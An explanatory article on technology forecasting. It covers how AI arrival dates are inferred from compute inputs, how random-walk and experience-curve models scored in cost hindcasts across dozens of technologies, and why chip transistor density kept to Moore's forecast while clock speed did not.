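# Why some technology inputs forecast well and others do not

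## Inputs, trends and how a forecast is scored

Technology forecasting estimates how fast a technology will improve and when it will reach a given level of cost or performance. One branch tries to predict when advanced AI will arrive. Forecasters define advanced AI in many ways, but they usually mean systems that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Their predicted dates have varied considerably. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a review and forecast from the AI Futures Project, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that such systems would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 changed this to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, writing in about 2000, each predicted the late 2020s. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" gave a median of 2050, meaning even odds of arrival by that year.

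Forecasters cannot extrapolate the arrival date of advanced AI directly. Extrapolation means forecasting by continuing a past trend at its past rate, which requires a series of past values, and advanced AI has never arrived before. Computing power, research budgets, the cost of gathering data and the efficiency of algorithms do have long series of past values. Each of these is an input, a measurable quantity that feeds technical progress, as distinct from the result it helps to produce. Forecasters therefore extrapolate the inputs and then infer a date from them.

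The argument needs a threshold for how much computation advanced AI requires. Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg estimated how many operations per second a human brain performs, and asked when computers would match it. Cotra compared computing trends with several estimates of the computation in brains and in evolution. Suppose advanced AI needs 1,000 times the computation of today's largest projects, and their computation grows tenfold a year. Advanced AI would then arrive in three years, or in four if the threshold were ten times higher. If instead growth were fivefold a year, it would arrive in a little over four years.

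Forecasters still work this way. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. They do this by estimating the "effective compute" that AI this capable would require. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses OpenAI's spending on computing from 2018 to 2025 and the company's own projections to estimate how much a compute slowdown would delay AI's progress on long tasks. The accuracy of both forecasts depends on how well their inputs are forecast.

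### Effective compute

The usual way to combine the inputs is to multiply them:

effective compute = spending × price-performance × length of training run × algorithmic efficiency

Training is the process that fits an AI model to its data. Researchers count the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Spending is what the developer pays for the chips. Price-performance is the computing speed that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. At 30 billion FLOP per second per dollar, a developer with $1 billion of chips can perform 3 × 10^19 FLOP per second, or about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days if the chips never sit idle.

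Algorithmic efficiency, or software progress, is how little computation it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. If better algorithms now reach the same performance with a third of the computation needed at some reference date, the run in the example is equivalent to 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP with the older algorithms. This is its effective compute, the computation used multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since the reference date. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes the same chain as two conversions, from dollars to operations and from operations to performance.

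In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown multiplied two trends from 2012 to 2018 to estimate a combined 7.5-million-fold gain. The computation used by the largest AI experiments rose 300,000-fold, and the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, fell by a factor of 25. They rightly called the estimate speculative, because the 25 comes from a single task. In machine translation, they found a 61-fold efficiency gain in only three years.

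Forecasters care mostly about growth. A quantity follows an exponential trend if it multiplies by the same factor every year. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double (for a falling quantity, the halving time is how long it takes to halve). An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from a research group that tracks these figures, puts growth in the training computation of frontier language models at 5 times a year since 2020. That is a doubling every 5.2 months, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Orders of magnitude are convenient because they add where factors multiply:

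| Input | Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips | 2.4× | 9.5 months | 0.38 |
| Price-performance | 1.5× | 21 months | 0.18 |
| Length of training run | 1.4× | 25 months | 0.15 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× | 8 months | 0.48 |
| Effective compute | 15× | 3 months | 1.2 |

The figures are round but realistic. Epoch AI gives 1.49 for the price-performance of AI chips since 2023 and 1.4 for the length of runs since 2020. Dividing the fivefold growth by those two leaves 2.4 for spending, which can be checked against training costs. The cost of a run depends on how many chips it uses and for how long, so it should grow by a factor of about 2.4 × 1.4, or 3.4, a year, close to Epoch AI's figure of 3.5. A forecaster who used that 3.5 for "spending" and then multiplied by run length would count the time twice.

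Splitting growth up like this also shows which parts cannot last. Nobody wants to wait years for a run to finish, and Epoch AI expects run length to stop growing around 2027, at about nine months. If nothing makes up for that, fivefold growth becomes 3.6-fold.

Algorithmic efficiency is the least certain row in the table. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects published estimates of its growth, which run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. The paper's own best estimate is 10, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. If that range is used in the table, effective compute grows between 10 and 250 times a year. A 1,000-fold increase would then take three years at the low end and fifteen months at the high end.

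The multiplication also assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale, which is not always true. A scale-dependent improvement is a better algorithm whose advantage grows with the amount of computation used, so part of what looks like software progress would disappear if spending stopped growing. There can also be a jump, a change far larger than the past trend would predict for the time elapsed, and a yearly average does not show when the next one will come. Finally, effective compute is always relative to some test of performance. As *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out, this makes it harder to measure than plain computation, and it is a good guide to what a model can do only if the test is a good guide too.

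### Random walks and experience curves

Real quantities deviate from their trends, and a forecast depends on whether the forecaster treats those deviations as temporary or lasting. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and compared two models. In the first, the trend is a fixed line, and after a bad year the cost is back near the line the next year. In the second, the random walk with drift, the quantity moves each year by an average step (the drift) plus a random shock, and the next step starts from wherever the shock left it. If a shortage raises a price by 20%, a forecaster using the fixed line expects the price to fall back, while one using the random walk applies the drift to the higher price.

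Farmer and Lafond prefer the random walk, which gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods. In this model shocks accumulate, so uncertainty grows with every year ahead, even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate the drift from a limited stretch of data, and any error in that estimate repeats every year.

An experience curve relates cost to production rather than to time. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who worked in the aircraft industry, reported that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time a plant doubled its production, as the physicist Doyne Farmer recounts in *Doyne Farmer on Complexity and Predicting Technological Progress*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. Wright's law is the general pattern that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. At 20%,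 a $100 item costs $80 after one doubling, $64 after two and about $51 after three. While production grows exponentially, Wright's law and a simple trend over time give the same forecast. When production stalls or surges, the two forecasts differ, and using Wright's law then requires forecasting production too.

### Extrapolations, roadmaps and expert opinion

People use the word "forecast" for three different activities. One is extrapolation, which *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes as fitting a line or curve to historical data and extending it. A major advantage of extrapolation is that forecasters can test it on past data. In a hindcast, the tester gives a method only the data up to some past date and compares its forecast with what followed.

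A roadmap is an industry's published schedule of technical targets, and it is partly a forecast and partly a plan. The companies that agree on the targets then spend money to meet them, so when they succeed, it is hard to tell how much they foresaw and how much they caused. Farmer, in the Hear This Idea interview, recalls a chip designer whose colleagues kept feeling that they were out of ideas, while everyone outside expected the next improvement on time. OpenAI's projections of its own spending are informative, but they are also partly plans, because OpenAI decides how much it spends.

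The third activity is asking experts. The best-known procedure is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation proposed in the 1950s for forecasting the effect of technology on warfare. Panel members answer in rounds and revise their answers after seeing the others'. Experts know things that no data series contains, but they also share the same information, follow one another and sometimes have a stake in the answer. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power, which were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades.

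*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested expert forecasts and model extrapolations for six energy technologies against the costs observed in 2019. The models came closer, but both approaches underestimated progress in almost every case. The sample is small and covers only one sector, but expert forecasts about AI do not inspire more confidence. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics' median date for AGI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition used in the question.

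### Scoring a forecast

Forecast errors for exponential quantities should be stated as factors, because percentage errors treat equal misses in opposite directions differently. If the forecast cost is $1,000 and the outcome is $100, the usual percentage error, which divides by the outcome, is 900%. If the forecast is $100 and the outcome is $1,000, the error is 90%, although both forecasts are off by a factor of ten. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) lists this asymmetry among the known faults of percentage measures. A forecast that is too low can never be wrong by more than 100%, so choosing methods by percentage error tends to favor those that guess low. Taking the logarithm of forecast divided by outcome fixes this by giving both misses the same size.

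The size of a forecast error is hard to interpret without the horizon, the time between the forecast and the outcome. An error of a factor of two means the growth rate was off by about 3.5% a year if the horizon was twenty years, but about 41% a year if it was two. Forecasts also succeed less often at longer horizons. Kott and Perconti, in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018), cite a study that counted 38–39% of technology forecasts as successful up to ten years out, and 14% beyond that.

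Another way to allow for the horizon is to compare the actual pace of change with the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, did this for their own scenario of AI progress, published in April 2025. By their count, quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. This unit suits forecasts of arrival dates because it converts directly into months early or late. The conversion depends on the input, since a factor of two in training computation corresponds to about five months at the current rate of growth, and a factor of two in price-performance corresponds to 1.7 years.

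When a forecast comes with a range, one test is whether the outcome fell inside it. About eight in ten of a forecaster's 80% ranges should contain the outcome. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent miss. In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. In November they estimated, from a report by the evaluation group METR, that the speed-up was 1.7. A single surprise of that size could be bad luck, and the 1.7 is itself an uncertain estimate, but the forecasters took it as a sign that the model was wrong and looked for the fault. A range can also be too wide to be useful. One from 1.1 to 300 will nearly always contain the outcome, but it is little help to anyone. Experts tend to make their ranges too narrow. In forecasts for 2030, Meng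 and colleagues found that experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'.

A forecast can also be scored against the wrong quantity. Farmer and Lafond call this the problem of invariant units. A kilowatt-hour of electricity stays much the same from decade to decade, but television sets improve, so a series of television prices understates progress. The problem takes several forms in AI. Epoch AI has estimated that training computation grew 4.2 times a year for models since 2018, while the dashboard gives 5 times a year for frontier language models since 2020. Both can be right, since they cover different models and periods, but the gap compounds to a factor of about 2.5 in five years, enough to make a good forecast look bad. Total spending is another quantity. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold,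 but those figures cover all the companies' computing, including daily service to customers.

### Famous trends and market prices

Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is famous because it held for decades. Trends that broke early do not get names, so testing extrapolation only on the trends people remember makes it look more reliable than it is. In the Hear This Idea interview, Farmer makes the same complaint about studies of star forecasters, saying it is easy to keep the good cases and leave out the bad ones.

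Large datasets reduce the problem but don't remove it. Farmer and Lafond dropped the 13 of their 66 technologies that showed no statistically significant improvement, among them crude oil, refined sugar and nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. This makes sense for a study of improving technologies, and they report that their basic results do not depend on which data they include. But they applied the filter to the full record, and a forecaster in 1970 could not have known which technologies would fail it. Their hindcasts therefore test extrapolation only on technologies that turned out to improve, which is an easier test than the one a forecaster faces.

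The other mistake is to confuse a cost with a market price. A cost is what the maker spends to produce a thing, a price is what the buyer pays, and the difference is the maker's margin, which changes with shortages and competition. Solar panels are the standard example. In the same Hear This Idea interview, Farmer describes how material shortages held their price roughly flat for much of the 2000s, until Chinese manufacturers entered the market in about 2010 and the price plunged. It would have been badly wrong to read the flat stretch as the end of technical progress, or the plunge as the new normal rate. Forecasts of AI need the price, because developers buy chips at market prices. But a price can fall for years because margins are shrinking, and that kind of fall stops when the margin is gone.

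## How simple extrapolation did across dozens of technologies

Cost records are useful for testing extrapolation because they cover many unrelated products. Farmer and Lafond kept 53 improving technologies and classed 39 of them as chemicals, including ethylene and aluminum. Four are electronic hardware: transistors, memory chips, hard disks and laser diodes. The others include solar modules, wind turbines, DNA sequencing and Japanese beer. Most of the records cover 20 years or less. Costs fell by about 3% a year for beer, 10% for solar modules and 39% for transistors.

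### The model and its errors

The random walk with drift models the natural logarithm of cost, so a constant percentage fall becomes a constant step. Each year's shock is drawn from a normal distribution whose standard deviation, K, is the technology's yearly volatility. If K is 0.15, the cost in a typical year ends up roughly 15% above or below where the drift alone would have taken it.

Farmer and Lafond forecast a technology's cost by averaging the yearly change in log cost over the last m years and continuing that trend from the latest cost. If a product cost $2.00 five years ago and costs $1.20 today, its cost has fallen 40%, so the forecast is $0.72 in five years and $0.43 in ten. The costs in between don't affect the forecast, because the average depends only on the first and last costs.

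They tested this with hindcasts from every year that had at least five yearly changes before it, forecasting each later year up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. A real forecaster would want far more than five changes, but a short window leaves more years to forecast.

Both sources of error, the future shocks and the misjudged drift, have a variance that is easy to work out. A horizon of τ years brings τ shocks, each with variance K², and their variances add up to K²τ. The drift is an average of m past steps, so its estimate has a variance of K²/m. After τ years the mistake in it is τ times as large and its variance is τ² times as large, or K²τ²/m. Together:

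variance of the log forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

Forecast error comes mostly from future shocks at short horizons and from misjudging the drift at long ones. The two contribute equally when the forecast horizon is as long as the history used to estimate the drift.

If K = 0.15, m = 20 and τ = 10, the bracket is 10 + 5 = 15 and the variance is 0.0225 × 15, or about 0.34. The standard deviation is then 0.58, a factor of about 1.8 either way (e^0.58). If the forecast cost is $100, about two outcomes in three should fall between $56 and $179. The factor would be about 2.3 with only five years of history, and still about 1.6 with an unlimited history, because more past data doesn't reduce the uncertainty from future shocks.

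This formula assumes that each year's shock is independent of the last, and it turned out to be too optimistic. The average squared error in the hindcasts was about twice what it predicts. Farmer and Lafond concluded that shocks are correlated, so that a bad year tends to follow a bad year. The records themselves may be partly responsible, since a yearly figure is often an average over the year, and averaging makes successive changes look related even when the underlying shocks are not. If each year carries over a fraction θ of the previous year's shock, the variance becomes:

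K²/(1 + θ²) × [(1 + θ² + 2θ(m − 1)/m)(τ + τ²/m) − 2θ]

For long horizons and long histories, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) give a shorter version in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that multiplies the original variance by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²).

The right value of θ is uncertain. Estimating it for each technology and averaging gives 0.25, but 0.63 best reproduces the errors in the hindcasts. In the worked example, the factor of 1.8 becomes 2.0 with the lower value and 2.2 with the higher one. The higher value is the safer choice for a forecaster. The gap between 0.25 and 0.63 may only mean that short records give poor estimates of θ, but something else, such as a drift that changes over time, could also be adding to the errors.

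A ten-year forecast of transistor costs will usually miss by far more than a two-year forecast of beer costs, so the raw errors can't sensibly be pooled. Farmer and Lafond therefore divided each log error by the size of error their model predicts for that technology and horizon. If the model is right, all the rescaled errors should follow one distribution, a bell curve with slightly fat tails. With θ at 0.63, they followed it closely. To check whether the small remaining mismatch could be due to chance, Farmer and Lafond simulated the whole dataset 10,000 times from the model. Depending on the measure, 16% to 21% of the simulations fitted worse than the real data, which gives no reason to reject the model. With θ at 0.25, only about 1% or fewer did, and the version with independent shocks failed even more clearly.

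A 15-year record of one technology is too short to show how ten-year forecasts of it usually turn out. If technologies differ only in their drift and volatility, a forecaster can also use the records of the other 52.

The 6,391 forecasts overlap heavily, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would. Long records also supply many more forecasts than short ones, and a single 79-year series on American milk accounts for 1,270, or about a fifth. But Farmer and Lafond report that giving every technology equal weight does not qualitatively change the results, and neither does dropping a random half of the technologies.

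Forecasts improved about as much as the formula predicts when the window of past data grew from 4 years to 16. If drifts had changed often, the older data would have made the forecasts worse. At horizons beyond about 11 years, costs tended to fall a little less than forecast, although few of the records are long enough to test this.

### Faster technologies are noisier

Volatility (K) rises with the rate of improvement. Farmer and Lafond fitted a line in which K equals 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement in log cost. The line accounts for 87% of the variation in K between technologies. They had no prior reason to expect this relationship and offer only brief guesses about its cause, such as a trade-off between risk and return.

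This is less of a problem than it first seems for forecasting dates in AI, whose inputs improve quickly. Such forecasts need the error in years, and a fast trend makes up for an error sooner. Dividing the log error by the drift converts it into years. The table does this for seven technologies, using the drifts and volatilities that Lafond and colleagues estimated and assuming 20 years of history, a ten-year horizon and independent shocks.

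| Technology | Yearly fall in cost | Volatility K | Typical error, as a factor | Typical error, in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disks | 45% | 0.31 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 36% | 0.38 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Solar modules | 11% | 0.15 | 1.8 | 4.9 |
| Ethylene | 6% | 0.06 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| Beer | 4% | 0.04 | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| Primary aluminum | 2% | 0.08 | 1.4 | 14 |

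It looks easy to forecast what aluminum will cost in ten years, but very hard to forecast when its cost will have fallen by a quarter. Transistors look hard to forecast on the first question and easy on the second. How well a date can be forecast depends on how volatile a technology's cost is relative to its average rate of change, and the fast-improving technologies in the table do rather well on that measure.

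The fitted line is only a rough guide, though, because five of the 53 technologies largely determine its slope. These five, the four kinds of hardware and DNA sequencing, were the only ones that improved by more than about 12% a year. Among the slower technologies, the rate of improvement is a poor predictor of volatility. Solar modules and polypropylene both improved by about 10% a year in Farmer and Lafond's data, but solar was twice as volatile.

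### Time or production

In this literature, "Moore's law" refers not just to the doubling of transistors but to the claim that a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, so that time alone is enough to forecast it. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested it against Wright's law and four other formulas on 62 technologies, with records of 10 to 39 years. The four were a version of Wright's law with a one-year delay, two formulas that combined simpler ones, and Goddard's law, which ties cost to annual production and so to economies of scale.

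Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law did worse at short horizons. A formula combining Moore's and Wright's laws fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that Nagy and colleagues removed it from the comparison. For every formula, the square root of the log error grew by about 0.025 a year, so the error itself grew at an accelerating rate. Errors differed about ten times more between technologies than between formulas, so the kind of technology matters more to a forecaster than the choice of formula. The technologies with the smallest errors included beer, sodium, refined sugar and aluminum, all of which improved slowly.

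Moore's law and Wright's law forecast almost equally well because production usually grows exponentially, as Devendra Sahal had pointed out in 1979. For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues estimate that the price fell 23% with each doubling of cumulative production, which grew by about 37% a year, or 0.46 doublings. Wright's law then implies that the price fell 11% a year, which matches the average yearly fall in the price record.

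Lafond and colleagues hindcast 51 technologies and gave Wright's law the exact figures for future production, which no real forecaster has. It still beat Moore's law only slightly, because cumulative production is a running total, which smooths out booms and slumps. By their approximation, the volatility of cumulative production is that of annual production times √tanh(g/2), where g is the yearly growth rate of production. If production grows 10% a year with a volatility of 10%, cumulative production has a volatility of only about 2%, which makes it hard to tell apart from a simple trend over time.

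Moore's law is more convenient while growth continues as usual. Wright's law is more useful when someone plans to change production, but only if production causes the fall in cost. Causation can also run the other way, because cheaper products sell more. Learning rates also vary by technology. In the same data, costs fell with each doubling of cumulative production by about 5% for wind turbines and 44% for transistors.

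A forecaster also has to decide whose production to count. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of the equipment that splits water to make hydrogen, found that different defensible choices lead to materially different cost projections, even at the same learning rate. The learning rate can also change. According to *From Sputnik to Starship*, the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit follows Wright's law closely, but has fallen faster per doubling since about 2010. The paper's central forecast is that the cost will fall from roughly $3,800 today to $300 in 2040, assuming the payload sent to orbit keeps growing at its 2010–2025 rate of 13.3% a year.

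### Two forecasts of solar power

Solar modules are the favorite example in this field because their cost has fallen so much. A watt of capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars, a fall by a factor of about 2,330. The price of coal, by contrast, has moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend.

Nagy and colleagues fitted a fixed trend line to the cost of residential solar electricity from 1977 to 2009 and forecast 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for 2020, with a range from 3 to 12 cents. A shortage of materials had recently pushed costs above the line, so their forecast begins with a sharp drop back to it.

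Farmer and Lafond used the random walk to forecast solar module prices from 2013. Their figures (a drift of −0.10, K of 0.15, 33 yearly changes and θ of 0.63) imply a median price of about 15 cents a watt in 2030, in 2013 dollars. One standard deviation is a factor of 2.8, which gives a range of about 5 to 42 cents. They put the chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013 at roughly 5%. Even for a technology with a famous trend, 33 years of data made it fairly certain that prices would fall but left a wide range for how far.

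Production is even harder to forecast than cost. Farmer and Lafond suspected that it departs from an exponential trend more systematically than cost does, and later work models it with S-curves, which rise quickly and then level off. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that solar power will supply between 18,000 and 290,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2050, a 90% range whose ends differ by a factor of 16. Cost forecasts that use such a production forecast in Wright's law are subject to this uncertainty too.

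### Models against experts

Meng and colleagues compared expert forecasts with extrapolations from four models based on Moore's or Wright's law, and the extrapolations did better. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists the six technologies compared as nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two types of electrolysis cell. No forecast was for more than ten years ahead. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports that the models' 5th-to-95th-percentile ranges were much more likely than the experts' to contain the actual 2019 cost, and that the models' medians were closer to that cost for five of the six technologies.

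Extrapolation underestimated progress in five of the six cases, whereas Farmer and Lafond found it slightly optimistic at long horizons, so the record does not support a standard correction in either direction. The five underestimates are also not independent evidence. Meng and colleagues think policies and market forces sped up progress across the whole energy sector, which could have pushed all the forecasts off in the same direction.

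Experts were even more pessimistic about batteries. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts that pointed to a battery pack price of around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Packs reached that price in 2024.

Experts are still often the only option for a new technology, because it has no record to extrapolate. They seem to do better when asked about the technology itself rather than its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much customization it needs, then researchers look up how fast costs fell for technologies with similar ratings. For concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar modules, the method's projected cost ranges overlapped the actual costs by 83–100%.

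### How a technology gets into the records

Nagy and colleagues included only technologies with at least ten unbroken years of cost and production figures for the same unit. This excludes technologies that were abandoned sooner or changed so much that the old unit stopped making sense. Farmer and Lafond likewise chose technologies mainly by whether data were available. Much of their chemical data comes from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group, and Lafond and colleagues note that the database draws on experience curves already in the literature. People are more likely to publish an experience curve when it fits the data well. Lafond and colleagues warn of "a strong sample bias" and think it almost surely produced the early finding that costs fall 20% per doubling of cumulative production.

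Nobody can measure this bias from the datasets, because they contain no figures for the missing technologies. The results can still help with an input such as chip prices, which has a long record of its own. But every technology in these hindcasts survived and was tracked through the last year of the test, and a forecaster can't be sure the same will be true over the next ten years. The error formula therefore describes forecast errors only for technologies that last, and forecasters have to add the risk that a technology doesn't.

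The three large studies are not independent, because they share authors and draw mostly on one collection, the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database. The database contains hardware but no software, so it offers no direct evidence on how well algorithmic efficiency can be extrapolated.

Lafond (2025), in *Forecasting technological progress*, reviews a decade of this work at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking, where most of it now takes place. The review also covers patent networks and diffusion curves, which track how widely people adopt a technology. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, warns that careless use of these curves can turn noisy and politically contested changes into "stories of inevitability". Better data may help more than better curves. The Oxford Martin School's *Doyne Farmer* page describes a new programme that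 will collect figures on energy technologies and on the spread and performance of AI. Our World in Data will host the figures.

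## Computer chips: density kept to forecast, clock speed did not

For decades the chip industry increased both the number of transistors (microscopic switches) on a chip and the chip's clock speed, which is the number of steps its switches can take together each second. Engineers published forecasts of both, often in the same tables. Transistor counts have stayed within a year or so of the trend Gordon Moore forecast in 1975, but clock speeds fell behind their forecasts in about 2004 and have grown by only about 2.5% a year since.

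### Moore's forecast

In 1965 Moore, who ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, wrote that the number of components on the most economical chip had been doubling every year, and he expected this to continue for at least ten years. The most economical chip lies between two extremes, because a chip with too few components wastes its packaging and one with too many is likely to contain a defect.

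In 1975 Moore lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years. Kyu recounts Moore's reasoning in *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*. The number of components had grown about 65,000-fold since the first planar circuit, which had a single transistor, or 16 doublings in roughly 16 years. Moore attributed a factor of about 640 to larger chips and finer features, and a factor of about 100 to better circuit and device design, which packed the components closer together. He thought better design could add only another factor of four. After that, growth would have to come from larger chips and finer features alone.

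Moore's forecast was better than extending the trend line would have been, because he split the trend into its sources and noticed that one was running out.

One way to test the revised rate is to project forward from Intel's 4004, a 1971 microprocessor with 2,300 transistors. Doubling every two years for the 53 years to 2024 gives 2,300 × 2^26.5, or about 218 billion transistors. Nvidia's Blackwell, an AI chip announced in 2024, has 208 billion.

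| Chip | Year | Projected from the 4004 | Actual | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 80386 | 1985 | 294,000 | 275,000 | 0.2 late |
| Intel Pentium | 1993 | 4.7 million | 3.1 million | 1.2 late |
| 90-nanometer processor | 2004 | 213 million | 140 million | 1.2 late |
| Intel Itanium ("Tukwila") | 2010 | 1.7 billion | 2 billion | 0.5 early |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 2024 | 218 billion | 208 billion | 0.1 late |

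The three earliest counts come from Kyu, and the Itanium's comes from Allan (2010), *2009 ITRS ORTC Technology Trends*. All five chips are prominent and most were flagships, so they make the fit look better than a random sample would. Blackwell is also two pieces of silicon in one package, each with 104 billion transistors, and a single piece is about two years behind the trend.

Transistor count is also not the same as density, because chips have grown. The 4004 measured about 12 square millimeters, so it had about 190 transistors per square millimeter. Nvidia's H100 of 2022 has 80 billion on 814 square millimeters, or about 98 million per square millimeter. That is 19 doublings in 51 years, or one every 2.7 years. The famous two-year doubling therefore depended partly on larger chips, and that source has nearly run out too, since the H100 is close to the largest area that a lithography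 machine can print at once. (Lithography is the process that prints a chip's pattern onto silicon with light.)

### How roadmaps helped the forecast come true

In the mid-1980s Japanese chip makers overtook American ones in market share. The US Semiconductor Industry Association responded partly by organizing shared research, and in 1992 it prepared the first industry roadmap. New editions followed in 1994 and 1997. In 1998 the association invited Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join, and the document became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). It ran until 2015. Its successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), published its first report in 2017.

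Chip makers needed common dates because no company makes everything a new generation of chips requires. (A generation is a new manufacturing process, traditionally with features about 0.7 times as wide as the last one's, so that twice as many transistors fit in the same area.) One company builds the lithography machines, while others supply the light-sensitive coatings, the masks that carry the pattern and the instruments that look for defects. A machine for printing finer lines is useless if the coating can't hold them. According to the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2011 Edition*, suppliers have to deliver trial tools and materials two to three years before production begins, so they have to start spending long before they know whether the other suppliers will be ready.

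The roadmap gave all of them the same schedule. Its tables listed the sizes, voltages and defect rates that the industry would need in each of the next 15 years. The working groups colored a cell white if a manufacturable solution existed, yellow if the solution was known but needed development, and red if nobody knew of one. The industry called the red cells the "Red Brick Wall". The 1994 edition also divided up the research. Companies would pay for the next two generations themselves, all parts of the industry would share the work on the two after that, and universities and government laboratories would lead the search for ideas beyond those.

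The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2013 Edition* (ITRS, 2013) accepts that the roadmap was partly a "self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies measured themselves against it. But chip makers had followed Moore's trend for about 25 years before the first roadmap, so the roadmap can't have created the trend. Kyu points out that few people have studied the roadmaps' effect, and that the roadmaps contained no plans for carrying out the research and took no account of markets.

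Industry roadmaps may have helped chipmakers go faster. The 1994 edition scheduled features of 0.13 micrometers for 2004 and 0.07 micrometers for 2010. By the dates Kyu lists, leading processors reached 0.13 in July 2001 and 0.065 in January 2006, three and four years early. Companies that all know the official date have a reason to beat it. But part of the lead may come from labeling, because the names of generations gradually stopped matching any dimension on the chip. For 2013, ITRS lists a "16/14" generation with a half-pitch (half the distance between neighboring wires) of 40 nanometers.

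The same 1994 tables overestimated memory capacity. They listed 64-gigabit memory chips for 2010, assuming that capacity would quadruple every three years. In 2010 Samsung had just begun mass production of a 4-gigabit chip, a sixteenth of the target. Part of the shortfall comes from chip size, because capacity depends on how large a chip the maker chooses to sell, and the 2009 roadmap assumed memory chips of under 60 square millimeters. Still, the shared schedule did not keep memory capacity on target, although it coincided with faster progress on feature size.

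### What the trend cost

The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling at nearly the same pace from the early 1970s to the 2010s, but each doubling took more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates the effective number of researchers by dividing semiconductor companies' research spending by the wage of skilled workers. By this measure, a doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Each researcher's contribution to the pace of doubling fell by about 7% a year, or by half every ten years.

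Some of the research went into lower power consumption and other improvements, so a factor of 18 probably overstates the increase in research needed for transistor growth alone. Even a much smaller factor would matter to a forecaster, because extrapolating Moore's law means assuming that companies will keep increasing their research budgets. They will do that only while the market for chips grows fast enough to pay for the increases.

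Kyu cites "Rock's law", under which the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, and puts that cost at $14 billion in 2015. The cost per transistor could still fall because each factory made so many more of them, but fewer companies could afford to compete as factories became more expensive. ITRS therefore loosened its definition of "production" in its 2013 edition so that a single leading company could set the date, with others expected to follow.

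### Why smaller transistors used to be faster

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor in every dimension and lower its voltage in the same proportion. The result, called Dennard scaling, explains why density and clock speed rose together. In one generation, with every length divided by 1.4:

1. The transistor's length and width fall to about 0.7 of their old values. Its area halves, so twice as many fit on the chip.
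2. The voltage also falls to 0.7. This keeps the electric field inside the transistor the same, and the current falls to 0.7.
3. The capacitance, which is the charge the transistor has to store for each volt, falls to 0.7.
4. The time it takes to switch is voltage × capacitance ÷ current, or 0.7 × 0.7 ÷ 0.7 = 0.7. The clock can run 1.4 times faster.
5. The power it uses is voltage × current, or 0.7 × 0.7, which is about half.
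6. Twice as many transistors, each using half the power, give off the same heat per unit of area.

Chip makers could therefore sell chips with twice the transistors, running 40% faster and no hotter for their size. But all of this depended on lowering the voltage, which became impossible because transistors leak current.

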